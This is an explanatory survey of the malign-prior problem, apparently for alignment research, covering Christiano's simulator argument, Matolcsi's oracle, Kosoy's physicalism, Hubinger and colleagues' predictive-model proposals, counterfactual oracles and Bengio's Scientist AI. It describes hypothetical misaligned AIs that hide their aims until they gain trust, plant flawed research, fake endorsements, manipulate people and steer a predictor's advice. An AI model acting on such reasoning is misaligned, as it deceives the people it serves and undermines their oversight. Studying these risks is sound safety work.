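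Christiano applied the idea of a better reasoner inside a worse prior to both simulated civilisations and neural networks, but the two arguments depend on different facts. A civilisation has to exist in a short program, guess how the program's output is read, and care about people in another universe. A reasoner inside a neural network instead has to emerge from training within the network's limited computation, have a goal that good predictions serve for a while, and recognise when they no longer do. nostalgebraist's objections about uncomputable priors and nested universes don't apply to such a reasoner, and doubts about whether training produces one don't affect the claim about the universal prior. Researchers can also train networks and test how they behave, whereas nobody can find the shortest program that predicts a camera's data.

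## Is the predictor wrong to believe it may be in a simulation?

When steering hypotheses hold most of the weight, the predictor in effect believes that it is in a simulation. Researchers disagree about whether this belief is a mistake. If it is correct, the trouble comes from how people use the predictions, and a more rational predictor wouldn't help. If it is a mistake, people might be able to build a predictor that avoids it.

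### An oracle's advice about a war

David Matolcsi argued in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the predictor may be reasoning correctly, and that an ordinary argument about simulations leads to the same result without the universal prior. In his story, people have built a superintelligent oracle that honestly tries to predict what they will observe. A neighbouring alien civilisation makes an unjust demand for territory, and by any normal calculation the people would win a war against it. They ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. The oracle predicts that the president is more likely to approve of giving in.

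Its argument has six premises:

1. The oracle's only aim is to predict observations, and simulated observations count like any others.
2. Civilisations elsewhere run many more simulations of oracles at pivotal decisions than there are real oracles facing such decisions.
3. An oracle that can't tell whether it is real should give each copy the same probability of being itself.
4. The simulators want to influence real oracles, so they show a good outcome after the option they favour and a bad outcome after the other.
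5. The oracle can estimate which option they favour. Here it judges that the aliens' values are more common across universes than human values.
6. People choose the option with the better forecast.

Suppose there are 999 simulated oracles for each real one, and the president's approval has the probabilities in the second and third columns below.

| Decision | Approval if real | Approval if simulated | Oracle's forecast | Forecast weighted by importance |
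|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 90% | 0% | 0.09% | 90% |
| Giving in | 20% | 100% | 99.92% | 20% |

The oracle's forecast is the average over all 1,000 copies, so the real case hardly affects it.

The number of simulations is a guess. Matolcsi expects many because each takes few resources, since a simulator needs to reproduce only the oracle and what it observes. But a civilisation gains from running them only if real oracles take into account that they may be simulated, and oracles have a reason to do so only if somebody runs the simulations. It would be just as consistent if nobody ran any and oracles ignored the possibility.

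It is also unclear whether a predictor could know what the simulators want. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* objected that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with every possible set of values, so believing it doesn't help the predictor work out which option the simulators would reward. Wyeth replied that if only one simple universe contains such simulators, the predictor can in principle work out their values, though this may be hard in practice. If many universes do, the simulators' values may still have enough in common to shift its predictions in one direction. Matolcsi suggests that all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that estimates their values and serves them.

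Counting copies also stops making sense if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the oracle needs another way to weight them. It could give each observer at each moment less weight the longer it takes to describe the observer's universe and place in it. Matolcsi understands the universal prior to work this way, which would make Christiano's argument the special case in which the oracle uses this weighting. With this weighting, the simulators may need only one simulation, if they run it somewhere easy to describe in a simple universe.

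Matolcsi finds it strange to weight places by how easy they are to point to. A friend who accepts the theory told him that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been good for our souls, since it made our experiences easier to point to. He also thinks we can ignore disputes about whether civilisations arise in tiny programs, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. This argument seems hasty, because under the universal prior extra copies must share the weight of their universe, as with Wei Dai's trillion copies of our planet.

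### Asking for the wrong thing

Even if the oracle is right about its own situation, its advice may be wrong for the people it advises. In the story, a farmer whose land has gone to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but it believes he is only a sentence the simulators have shown it. Both may be reasoning correctly from what they know.

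Telling the oracle to assume that the people are as real as it is would remove this disagreement but not the danger, because a simulation could include the people too. Many pivotal decisions will probably come while humanity still lives on or near one planet, and simulating a planet's population would take few resources compared with those gained by controlling the future of a universe.

Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was to ask for probabilities. A real decision may settle who controls a large part of the universe, while a simulated one usually affects only the resources the simulators have set aside for it. People who want to do as much good as possible should therefore weight each case by its importance. The last column of the table counts the real case as a million times as important as each simulated one, and war comes out well ahead.

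He applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is probably in a simulation when he writes about simulations, and that he might soon see a message of thanks in the sky before his simulators switch him off. But he wouldn't bet $100 on it, because the money would be worthless if he won.

This correction works only if the simulated cases matter less in total, not just individually. In the example, 700,000 simulations for each real oracle would make the two options equal. Matolcsi accepts that some simulations may be very large, or that simulators may reward people in their own universe. He still expects decisions outside simulations to matter more overall, because a civilisation that can run huge simulations must control an even larger universe.

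Christiano made a similar suggestion in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. An agent could choose actions by their expected value and use predictions only to help it do so. Steering hypotheses might then dominate its predictions about its own experiences without dominating its view of what is valuable. But somebody has to specify what is valuable, and Christiano thought that if people left the agent to learn this by predicting a human's behaviour, the simulators could attack that prediction instead.

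### The summoned sage

In her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Vanessa Kosoy blames the predictor. She illustrates the fault with a story about a sage who wakes without memories inside a chalk circle. Seven wizards have summoned her for her godlike intelligence, because creatures from an abyss are about to break into their world. The sage wants to help, and soon understands the world's physics far better than the wizards do. But she can't see why she should be the sage rather than a wizard, a milkmaid or some water in the sea.

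The sage can't answer this from the laws of physics, so she studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want, which Kosoy calls metacosmology. This study suggests that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate this world from her point of view so that she would conclude she was in such a simulation. The simulation hypothesis explains the world's physics no better than the ordinary hypothesis, but it explains very well why she is the sage, so she decides to do what the simulators want.

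The sage's puzzle corresponds to extra bits in a hypothesis's description. A Cartesian predictor's hypotheses have to produce its own observations, and physical laws alone don't do that. An honest hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate the state of the physical world into what one particular sensor records. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy points out that a few elegant equations may describe the world, but translating quantum fields into a camera's pixels is extremely complicated. Simulators can write the same pixels into something that is easy to describe in their own physics, such as the spins of certain particles. If this makes the whole steering hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the honest one, the predictor will assign it about 10^30 times the probability.

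Kosoy thinks the danger arises if a predictor prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can reason about what other universes contain (metacosmology). The predictor doesn't have to use the universal prior or run the simulators' universe. She considers a preference for simplicity necessary for any powerful agent, and thinks it unsafe to rely on an AI being too weak for metacosmology, because a more capable version might not be. That leaves the second condition to remove, that the predictor's hypotheses are about its own observations.

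Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that a sensible mind would act on such reasoning. He couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any argument about other universes, and was confident that no such argument would persuade him to stab his family. Kosoy replied that people accept surgery, and that they do strange things because they expect heaven or hell. She added that metacosmology would be more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could.

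Byrnes asked why an AI would believe something that Kosoy herself didn't. Kosoy answered that the argument depends on who is considering it, because simulators have a reason to target a powerful AI but not a milkmaid. Matolcsi's oracle and the farmer disagree in the same way, but Kosoy takes the disagreement as evidence that the predictor is badly designed.

Byrnes preferred to train an AI to avoid rethinking its whole picture of the world on such grounds, and to stop and ask people when its motives conflicted. (Arbital's advice against letting an AI model distant superintelligences has a similar purpose.) Kosoy objected that an AI that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything, but that if it ignored slight conflicts, the steering hypotheses would prevail, because the AI would consider them much more likely than the honest one.

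### A predictor that doesn't expect to be a computer

Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was a sound way to reason. He thought that if it gave serious weight to being in a simulation, then so should we, and nobody would be attacking it. He partly changed his mind in 2025, after talking with Kosoy and others, particularly Sam Eisenstat, at a conference on agent foundations.

Wyeth was persuaded because the universal prior gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which its data go to a predictor. We know that anything that predicts our universe from inside it must be part of it, running on a brain or a machine. The universal prior doesn't include this knowledge, so steering hypotheses can save bits on the pointer to a sensor. Wyeth concluded that anyone thinking about security should expect a mistaken assumption like this to be exploitable, even before knowing exactly how.

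Wyeth compares the argument to one for the existence of God. Someone who believes that minds are separate from matter might find it surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, and conclude that a thinking creator wanted them to exist. Wyeth at first expected the universal prior to count against such reasoning because it adds an unnecessary creator. He now believes that the prior gives it more weight than we should.

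But this is a reason to suspect a weakness, and Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice. Any robot would have to use an approximation, which might not have the same fault. He isn't sure whether the question is purely academic. Matolcsi also thinks the argument probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

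### Describing the world from outside

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a possible fix, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each event one probability, while an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose worst expected result within that set is best. This lets it reason about a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe fully, such as one that contains other agents predicting its behaviour.

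The physicalist part changes the hypotheses so that each one describes the physical universe and the outputs of computer programs together, with no reference to the agent's sensors. The agent knows its own program and looks for places where the universe runs it. It treats the inputs to those runs as observations that the hypothesis predicts.

To decide whether a universe runs a program, the agent compares what the universe would be like if the program gave different outputs. For example, to find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input and two possible outputs, "lift the left hand" and "lift the right hand". If the physical universe would look the same either way, there is no evidence that the program is running there. If the two cases have no possible physical state in common, the program is certainly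 running. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that it is running. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform does this for every program.

Kosoy shows the difference by imagining that somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. For a Cartesian predictor, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black is simple, because "all pixels black" is a simple event in its own data. Described from outside, the same hypothesis makes the laws of the universe depend on one particular camera, which takes many bits to specify, so the physicalist agent gives it very little weight.

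Steering hypotheses lose much of their advantage for the same reason. The honest hypothesis no longer needs complicated bridge rules, so the simulators can't save bits by offering simpler ones. Running more copies of the agent wouldn't help them either, because it makes no difference to this agent whether a universe runs its program on a given input once or eighty times. This undercuts Matolcsi's premise about counting copies.

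Kosoy claims only that this removes the astronomical advantage of steering hypotheses, not that it eliminates them. In the comments on Wentworth's review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano agreed that removing bridge rules takes away one of their advantages, but he thought they would keep another large one unless the agent chose its actions by expected value, as he had suggested. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and asked what a simulation hypothesis would explain about those laws that the true hypothesis wouldn't. Their exchange didn't settle how much of the advantage would remain.

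The theory also restricts what an agent can want. An agent can never be certain that a program is not running, since a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal that it is. An agent that judges actions by their worst case therefore can't usefully prefer that a program not run. For example, if one program is a person living happily and another is a person who wishes they didn't exist, the agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy accepts that this restriction is the theory's strangest and most controversial feature.

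When AXRP interviewed her in April 2022, the most relevant results were still conjectures. She and Appel had not proved any bounds on the agent's losses, although she thought their ideas would lead to some simple ones. She also hoped to prove a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that rational people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. Cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's prior is about its own observations. If physicalist agents in the same universe had to agree, an AI couldn't conclude that it was in a simulation while its users, with the same evidence, concluded they weren't.

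Designers might not need to build physicalism in, since a Cartesian agent might discover it. One of the agent's hypotheses could be a physicalist agent that tries to predict well so that the Cartesian agent gives it more weight. Kosoy suspects that this would help against simulators but might be "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the hypothesis would be an agent with its own goal.

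### Predictors that predict themselves

The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues studied in 2025 are part of the world in a different sense, because their hypotheses cover both an agent and its surroundings. This is mainly meant to let learning agents predict one another consistently and cooperate. For example, two identical agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do) because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

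This doesn't make them physicalists in Kosoy's sense. In the paper, a "universe" is a probability distribution over one agent's history of actions and observations. A hypothesis that starts from the laws of physics would still need bridge rules to produce that history, so simulators could still save bits by offering simpler rules. The paper doesn't mention malign hypotheses in its requirements for a theory of such agents or in its list of limitations. Its agents are also impossible to compute, and according to the paper, practical approximations will probably violate the condition that guarantees accurate predictions in the long run.

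A result from Meulemans and colleagues suggests that self-prediction could even make an agent easier to manipulate. An ordinary agent may believe that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, and because it never changes, it never finds out that it is wrong. An agent that predicts its own actions can also take a change as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of behaviour, there are beliefs under which such an agent would consider exactly that behaviour best. The theorem is not about simulators, but a simulator's threat to punish every act of disobedience would work in the same way.

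### Ignoring the simulators

An agent might instead refuse to be influenced, as someone might refuse to ever pay a blackmailer. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that the problem comes from bad decision theory more than from bad beliefs. Simulators who want to influence an agent will simulate it only if they expect it to do what they want. An agent that would ignore them can therefore conclude that it probably isn't in such a simulation.

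The policy protects the agent only if simulators can tell that the agent has adopted it. Suppose a simulation uses one unit of resources and a successful manipulation gains the simulators a million. If they think that one agent in a thousand will obey and can't tell which, they expect to gain a thousand units from each simulation. They may therefore simulate the agents that would refuse along with the rest.

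Another commenter replied that choosing any policy already requires beliefs about the situation, and those beliefs come from the prior. To the agent, a steering hypothesis is just a belief about the world. The agent might expect disaster after almost every action, with no sign that simulators were responsible. If it then decided that its beliefs were a form of manipulation, that conclusion would also come from the prior. The first commenter answered that an agent should consider what would happen if its decisions ignored the simulation. The simulators would then have no reason to create the simulation, so the simulation hypothesis would have a probability of zero. But nobody has worked out exactly how to define this calculation, and the two commenters disagreed about what it meant.

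The objection seems decisive for a system that only predicts. Such a system averages its hypotheses and doesn't choose how to respond to them, so its users would have to adopt the policy. They could refuse to act on any prediction that depended on simulators, but they would need a way to recognise such predictions. If the predictor outputs only that the president will approve of giving in, they can't tell whether the predicted reason is a good treaty or a reward from outside the universe.

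If an agent does choose its actions, and a reward that simulators seemed to offer doesn't arrive, the agent has evidence against the simulation, Wyeth noted. Threats may stay credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never sees whether anyone would have carried them out. The evidence from a broken promise may also come too late, if the agent has already handed over power in return for the reward.

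## What does a predictive model output when a misaligned AI may have written the text?

Matolcsi's simulators had to copy an oracle's world before they could influence its advice. A language model can pass on a hostile author's influence without any such simulation, because an AI in our own world may be the most likely author of the document the model has to continue. Hubinger and colleagues examined this case in 2023. Given a prompt, the model infers what state of the world probably led its "camera" (the process that turns events into training text) to record that prompt, including who wrote it. It then predicts what the camera would show next.

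In one of their examples, the prompt reports that Hubinger himself has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while a model with evidence that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. The prompt mentions neither reason, but the model's continuation will depend on which one it infers.

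### Working out who the author is

Suppose that AIs write 1 per cent of research reports and humans write the rest. The prompt contains the opening of an exceptionally good report, of a quality that one AI report in a thousand and one human report in a million reach. Out of 100 million reports, AIs write 1 million, of which 1,000 are this good, and humans write 99 million, of which 99 are this good. AIs therefore wrote 1,000 of the 1,099 reports that fit the prompt, or 91 per cent.

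If half of those AIs are misaligned, they wrote 500 of the 1,099, so a request for one complete report has about a 45 per cent chance of returning what a misaligned AI would have written. That report might not look suspicious, since a misaligned AI that wanted people's trust would write much as an aligned one would until it could gain by writing differently.

These figures are invented, but the same calculation shows how a more demanding prompt changes the odds that the author is an AI. Those odds equal the ratio of AI-written to human-written reports, multiplied by how many times more likely an AI is than a human to produce the text in the prompt. Asking for a report with a later date usually raises the ratio, and asking for better work raises the multiplier.

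| Share of reports that AIs write | AI 10 times likelier to write one this good | 100 times likelier | 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Each entry is the probability that the author is an AI. If half the AIs are misaligned, the probability that the author is a misaligned AI is half that. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely outstanding humans, but by 2022 a computer had almost certainly played any sufficiently strong game.

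They also saw what may be an early sign of this inference in a version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "The future of AI", the model produced several paragraphs about jobs and misuse, then a statement that an AI writer had written the article. When they asked for the author immediately after the title, the output was "Sophia". The model may have inferred from its own text that the author was an AI. But it had also had further training, which might have taught it to describe itself as an AI, and articles written by AIs may be more likely to end with a line about authorship. Experiments could test whether current models infer authors in this way.

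A later date raises the risk only if the model predicts the actual future. A model trained on past text might treat an article dated 2050 as one written today with a false date. When Hubinger and colleagues asked the same model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article with a later date. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. They concluded, without much confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

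Developers could change this by training a model on text in chronological order, or by labelling each document with its real date and web address. But having the model predict text from the present isn't clearly safer. If a complete solution to a hard problem appears today, something very unusual must have happened, and a hidden AI is one possible explanation.

### An author in our own world

The misaligned AI that may have written the text belongs to the world the model is trying to predict, so this danger doesn't require a distant civilisation. It also doesn't require the model to use the universal prior or make any mistake.

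A model can predict text from a misaligned AI even if no such AI exists, as long as it understands that one is possible and roughly what it might do. A good model will assign some probability to such an AI existing, even if none of its training text came from one, and will raise that probability when a prompt describes something humans were unlikely to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect models to predict the writing of malign superintelligences before any real one exists.

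It is difficult to use predictions of the future to reduce the danger from AI. Predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to take over, but then people have less need of help. If takeover is likely, the model will often predict text written by a misaligned AI. A prompt can reduce the overall danger only if it makes the model predict a safer author than the one we would otherwise get.

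The AI may also suspect that someone is predicting it, which affects both what it writes and how likely the model is to predict it. It could plant research for a model to reproduce, with a flaw that would harm only the model's users. It could also bring about the observations that people are likely to put in prompts. Suppose a prompt describes a solution to alignment with endorsements from ten respected researchers. Without interference, those endorsements might be extremely unlikely. But an AI that expected the prompt could fake or manipulate all ten, so if such an AI exists, they are almost certain to appear.

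This resembles the anthropic update, since the AI gains weight by concentrating on situations where people use a predictor. But the AI can use ordinary historical records to learn what those people tend to ask. Even if most malign AIs had no interest in doing this, the danger would remain as long as the model predicted that some would.

Humans in the predicted world might also suspect that they are being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine running a company by having a model predict an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The predicted Gates might notice that his answers were being used to run a company, decide that he was in a simulation, and change his behaviour. Prompts that describe plausible events should make this less likely.

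### Asking for human work

A person could tell the model that a human wrote the report. Extra evidence might help, such as a trusted web address, news coverage, and cryptographically signed statements from researchers. But these are all still only things the camera might observe, and a misaligned AI could write under a human name and arrange for the other evidence. Each added detail also makes the whole observation less likely, which can make an unusual explanation relatively more likely.

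Developers might instead remove AI-generated text from the training data, hoping the model learns to predict the output of a camera that never records what AIs write. The model could still know that AIs exist, as someone who has read only human authors can. Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this approach would work. First, if any AI text gets through the filter, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the data. Second, nobody knows how to control which rule a model learns about its camera. Third, an AI that could manipulate people could get a human to write what it wanted, so the text really would come from a human.

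Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking for less ambitious work, which means moving left in the table. If a group of experts could plausibly have written the report, the model has less reason to predict that an AI wrote it. Users could list requests from modest to ambitious and stop when the answers stop improving, since asking a model for more than it can do adds risk without benefit. This approach limits the model to what a very capable group of people could do in good conditions, perhaps over five years. The researchers hope this would be enough to help align the next generation of models, but they don't claim it would work for every model, however capable.

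### Asking for earlier dates

AIs write a smaller share of documents at earlier dates, so asking for text from an earlier date moves us up the table. If the earlier date reduces their share from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the probability that an AI wrote the report in the example falls from 91 per cent to 50 per cent. A developer could train the model only on text from before some cutoff date and ask only about the period up to the present. The probability the model assigns to a superintelligence already existing would then be roughly what was reasonable at the cutoff date.

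Training only on older text prevents a model from learning from newer text or predicting research that depends on it. Training on everything and then asking about an alternative past avoids this limitation but makes the prompt ambiguous. A model trained on text from 2022 has learned that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt describes one, the model might predict text from the alternative history its users wanted, but it might also treat the document as fiction or as a sign that something has tampered with the historical record.

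Even a model trained only on old text may represent the fact that somebody later built it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the model could take this as given and predict only histories that lead to its own creation. Those histories contain at least one powerful AI, the model itself, even though asking about the past was meant to avoid powerful AIs.

### Asking for worlds without advanced AI

A prompt could also describe events that would prevent people from building advanced AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing the destruction of chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a large rise in the price of computing. In their most extreme example, a nuclear war sets civilisation back but enough alignment researchers survive to keep working for many years. Users can describe these events without wanting them to happen, because they want only the research that people in such a world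 would write.

The weakness is that these events affect only AIs that people have yet to build. Suppose the model thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that a malign superintelligence already exists and can fake whatever the prompt describes. The probability that it is responsible for the observation then depends on how likely the events would be without it:

| Probability of the described events without the AI | Probability that the AI is responsible |
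|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

A prompt can therefore describe only moderately unlikely events before it does more harm than good. If the AI could anticipate the prompt only one time in ten, people could safely describe events ten times less likely. The limit also depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which its users may misjudge. A model with a better understanding of international politics might assign nuclear war a far lower probability than they do. By the time anyone can build such a powerful predictor, uncertainty about what other laboratories have built may also raise the hidden AI's probability well above one in 10,000.

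### Splitting the task, or accepting an AI author

People could split a long research project into parts and ask the model about each one separately, with each part covering a short period in which a new AI is unlikely to appear. This works best when the parts can be done in parallel. If people give the first result back to the model and ask it to continue, they are describing a world where a year's research appeared overnight, which suggests that an AI did it. This problem rules out many schemes for breaking a question into smaller ones. Training on the answers would also introduce AI-generated data, a difficulty that also affects amplification.

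Running many parts side by side can increase the risk of getting a malign author's text. If each of 100 independent requests has a 1 per cent chance of returning such text, the chance that at least one will is about 63 per cent. However, if the model already assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to malign AIs existing, the requests will all be safe or all be dangerous, so making more adds little risk.

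Alternatively, people could accept that the author may be an AI and try to make it more likely that the AI is safe. A prompt might describe a world where every major laboratory uses a method its users consider safe, or where there is more testing and cooperation than in reality. But people would need to know which method to name. If the model gives a method some chance of working, a prompt stating that it worked will raise that probability. If the model gives it almost no chance, the prompt will instead raise the probability that the people in the document were mistaken or manipulated. Hubinger and colleagues think this approach is most useful as a backup, in case a prompt meant to exclude AI authors fails to do so.

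Another possibility is to accept only answers that a computer can verify, such as formal proofs. The computer would then reject a false proof no matter who wrote it. But most useful research can't be put in this form, and a person who reads a valid proof might still be vulnerable to something else in the text.

People could also ask the model how to prompt it safely. Humans seem more likely to solve that problem than all of alignment, so a solution would be weaker evidence that an AI wrote the text. But people would have to trust this answer before they had a reliable way to get trustworthy ones.

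### What does the model think its camera is?

All these remedies assume that the model is predicting text from our world. Hubinger and colleagues therefore require it to represent its camera as something fixed and physical. It might learn, for example, to predict what appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Its predictions could allow for uncertainty about exactly how the text was collected, as long as they considered only physical processes that exist in the world.

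A model without a fixed assumption about how its data was produced might allow for any process that could have produced it. The real websites and a perfect copy of them inside a simulation both fit the training text, so the model would give some weight to each, as a predictor using the universal prior does. Whoever ran the simulation could then influence the prediction by changing what happened next in it. The probability that the model assigns to the simulation need not be close to 1 for this to matter, since an unlikely prompt can raise it.

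A prompt might report that a random number generator produced exactly the number its users needed. That would be a remarkable coincidence in the real world, but a simulator could easily arrange it. The probability of a simulation therefore sets another limit on how unlikely a prompt can safely be. Asking about an earlier date or adding evidence doesn't lower this probability, because simulators can copy both the past and the evidence.

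A model with a fixed camera might assign a fairly high probability to someone simulating our world, but it would still predict what the real websites show. Kosoy's physicalism pursues a similar aim through the mathematics of an agent's hypotheses, while Hubinger and colleagues' approach depends on training to produce a model that represents its camera in the right way.

A predictive model might never consider the hypothesis that its data comes from a simulation, because doing so would use capacity without helping it predict ordinary text. But if the model learns a general method of searching for explanations of its data, that search will cover simulations with no extra effort. Such a method may also be simpler to learn than a fixed "camera", meaning a fixed account of how the data is collected, because the fixed camera needs a rule that excludes simulated ones.

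A deceptive model predicts well in training because doing so serves some other goal. It may be simple too, because it can work out what to predict whenever it needs to. But it still has to represent its own goal, and Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is a simple enough goal to compete with that one. They suggest collecting data in the way that is easiest to describe, which would make the fixed camera simpler. They still think people would need to examine the model's internals to be confident of what it had learned.

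### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

An older proposal is meant to make a predictor safe by changing when it gets its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected that nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism, a subsystem that occasionally causes an "erasure event", in which the users never see the answer. The oracle's score depends only on how well its answer predicts what happens on those occasions.

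For example, a company might ask an oracle for next year's share price. One time in ten, chosen at random, a machine seals the answer and scores it a year later against the real price. The other nine times, people read the answer, but it isn't scored. Since the oracle can't distinguish the two cases in advance, it maximizes its expected score by always predicting the price that would result if nobody read the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. Nothing in the copy where people read the answer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that copy.

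This design was meant to prevent self-fulfilling predictions, which are a separate problem from who wrote the text. If the company asks for next year's best research report, and a misaligned AI would write it whether or not anyone read the oracle's answer, the highest-scoring answer is that AI's report. People will then read it nine times out of ten. They could have a trusted team write the report whenever an erasure occurred, so that the oracle would learn to predict the team, but its answers would then be limited to what the team could write.

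Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a little information. If it picks one of four bridge designs people have already checked, its answer contains just two bits, too few for a manipulative essay. A malign author could still pick the worst of the four, and the oracle can't supply a design nobody has thought of. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant of the counterfactual oracle in which erasures happen only in the imagined world it uses for planning, so no real answer has to be thrown away.

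Hubinger and colleagues adapt the idea to prompts. People would promise to ignore the model's output if a random number generator produced a certain number, and then give the model a prompt saying that it had. If the chance of that number is one in a million, and the model gives a probability of one in 10,000 to an AI having tampered with the generator to produce it, tampering is about 100 times more likely than chance to explain the result. Using a number with a one-in-ten chance would reduce the probability of tampering to about 0.1 per cent. But other predictive models in that world might still be predicting this one's output, which would then matter even if nobody read it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think a prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AIs.

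### Asking what is true instead of what someone would write

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of predictor, which they called a Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and people could use it to help build more intelligent AIs safely. To keep it from developing goals, they proposed a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world and, as one option, asking it only about counterfactual situations. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI* that the design aims for high intelligence while limiting the system's means of acting and how far it pursues goals.

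*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposal a mathematical form. The training data distinguish a record that somebody made a claim from a statement that the claim is true. For instance, an engineering report becomes "this author claimed on this date that the bridge is safe", and the predictor has to estimate the probability of the hypothesis "the bridge is safe". People would ask how probable that hypothesis is, instead of asking for a continuation of the report.

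This predictor gives less weight to the report if a misaligned AI may have written it. Suppose the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of being safe before anyone reads the report. Honest authors call a bridge safe 90 per cent of the time when it is and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, while misaligned AIs always call it safe. If the author is certainly honest, a report that calls the bridge safe raises the probability that it is safe to 90 per cent. If there is a 45 per cent chance that the author is a misaligned AI, the same report raises the probability only to 65 per cent. In that case, the ordinary language model would imitate the misaligned AI nearly half the time.

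During training, the predictor must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever somebody claims X, so that it learns to use factual statements. It would also learn directly from measurements, completed computations and proofs. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Once the predictor is in use, a separate program uses it to estimate how likely a specified harm is if an answer is released, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set factor.

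Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause the specified harm too often even with this check in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be sorted into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply the fraction within a group by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the fraction in any group after training would be at most one in a million.

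The inequality is simple, so the conclusion depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or by a very large amount. They argue that C is small because training doesn't reward effects on the world. But Christiano worried that a reasoner with its own goal might be a good way to make accurate predictions. In that case, training could favour such reasoners for their accuracy alone, and C could be large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary features such as capability might be associated with danger, and their result assumes that this association is weak.

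In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows about the world, not just what an observer would see. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the proposal doesn't fully solve ELK, because the predictor might have internal knowledge that it can't put into words. It also specifies what converting raw text into claims and facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from donors.

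The proposal also doesn't rule out the older worry about simulators. The predictor's target is the set of probabilities a perfect reasoner would reach from the training data and a prior, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. They assume that this prior is neutral and gives little weight to models capable of sustaining a harmful plan. Christiano's argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since a short description of a universe can produce agents with harmful plans without mentioning the plans. The hypotheses here describe facts about the world instead of outputting a sensor's data, which may remove some of the simulators' advantage. But they also have to explain which statements ended up in the training data, and a simulator could be a simple explanation for that. If the target gave such hypotheses a lot of weight, training the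 predictor to match it more closely wouldn't help.

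## Does imitating AI-assisted deliberation push a learner to model other AIs' goals?

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has a fixed target, the probabilities a perfect reasoner would give. Amplification and distillation sets a target that moves every round, because the human whose answers the learner imitates has consulted the previous model. If the human asks that assistant one sub-question, then

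probability of answer a = the sum over all replies r of A(r) × H(a | r)

where A(r) is the probability that the assistant gives reply r, and H(a | r) is the probability that the human then writes a.

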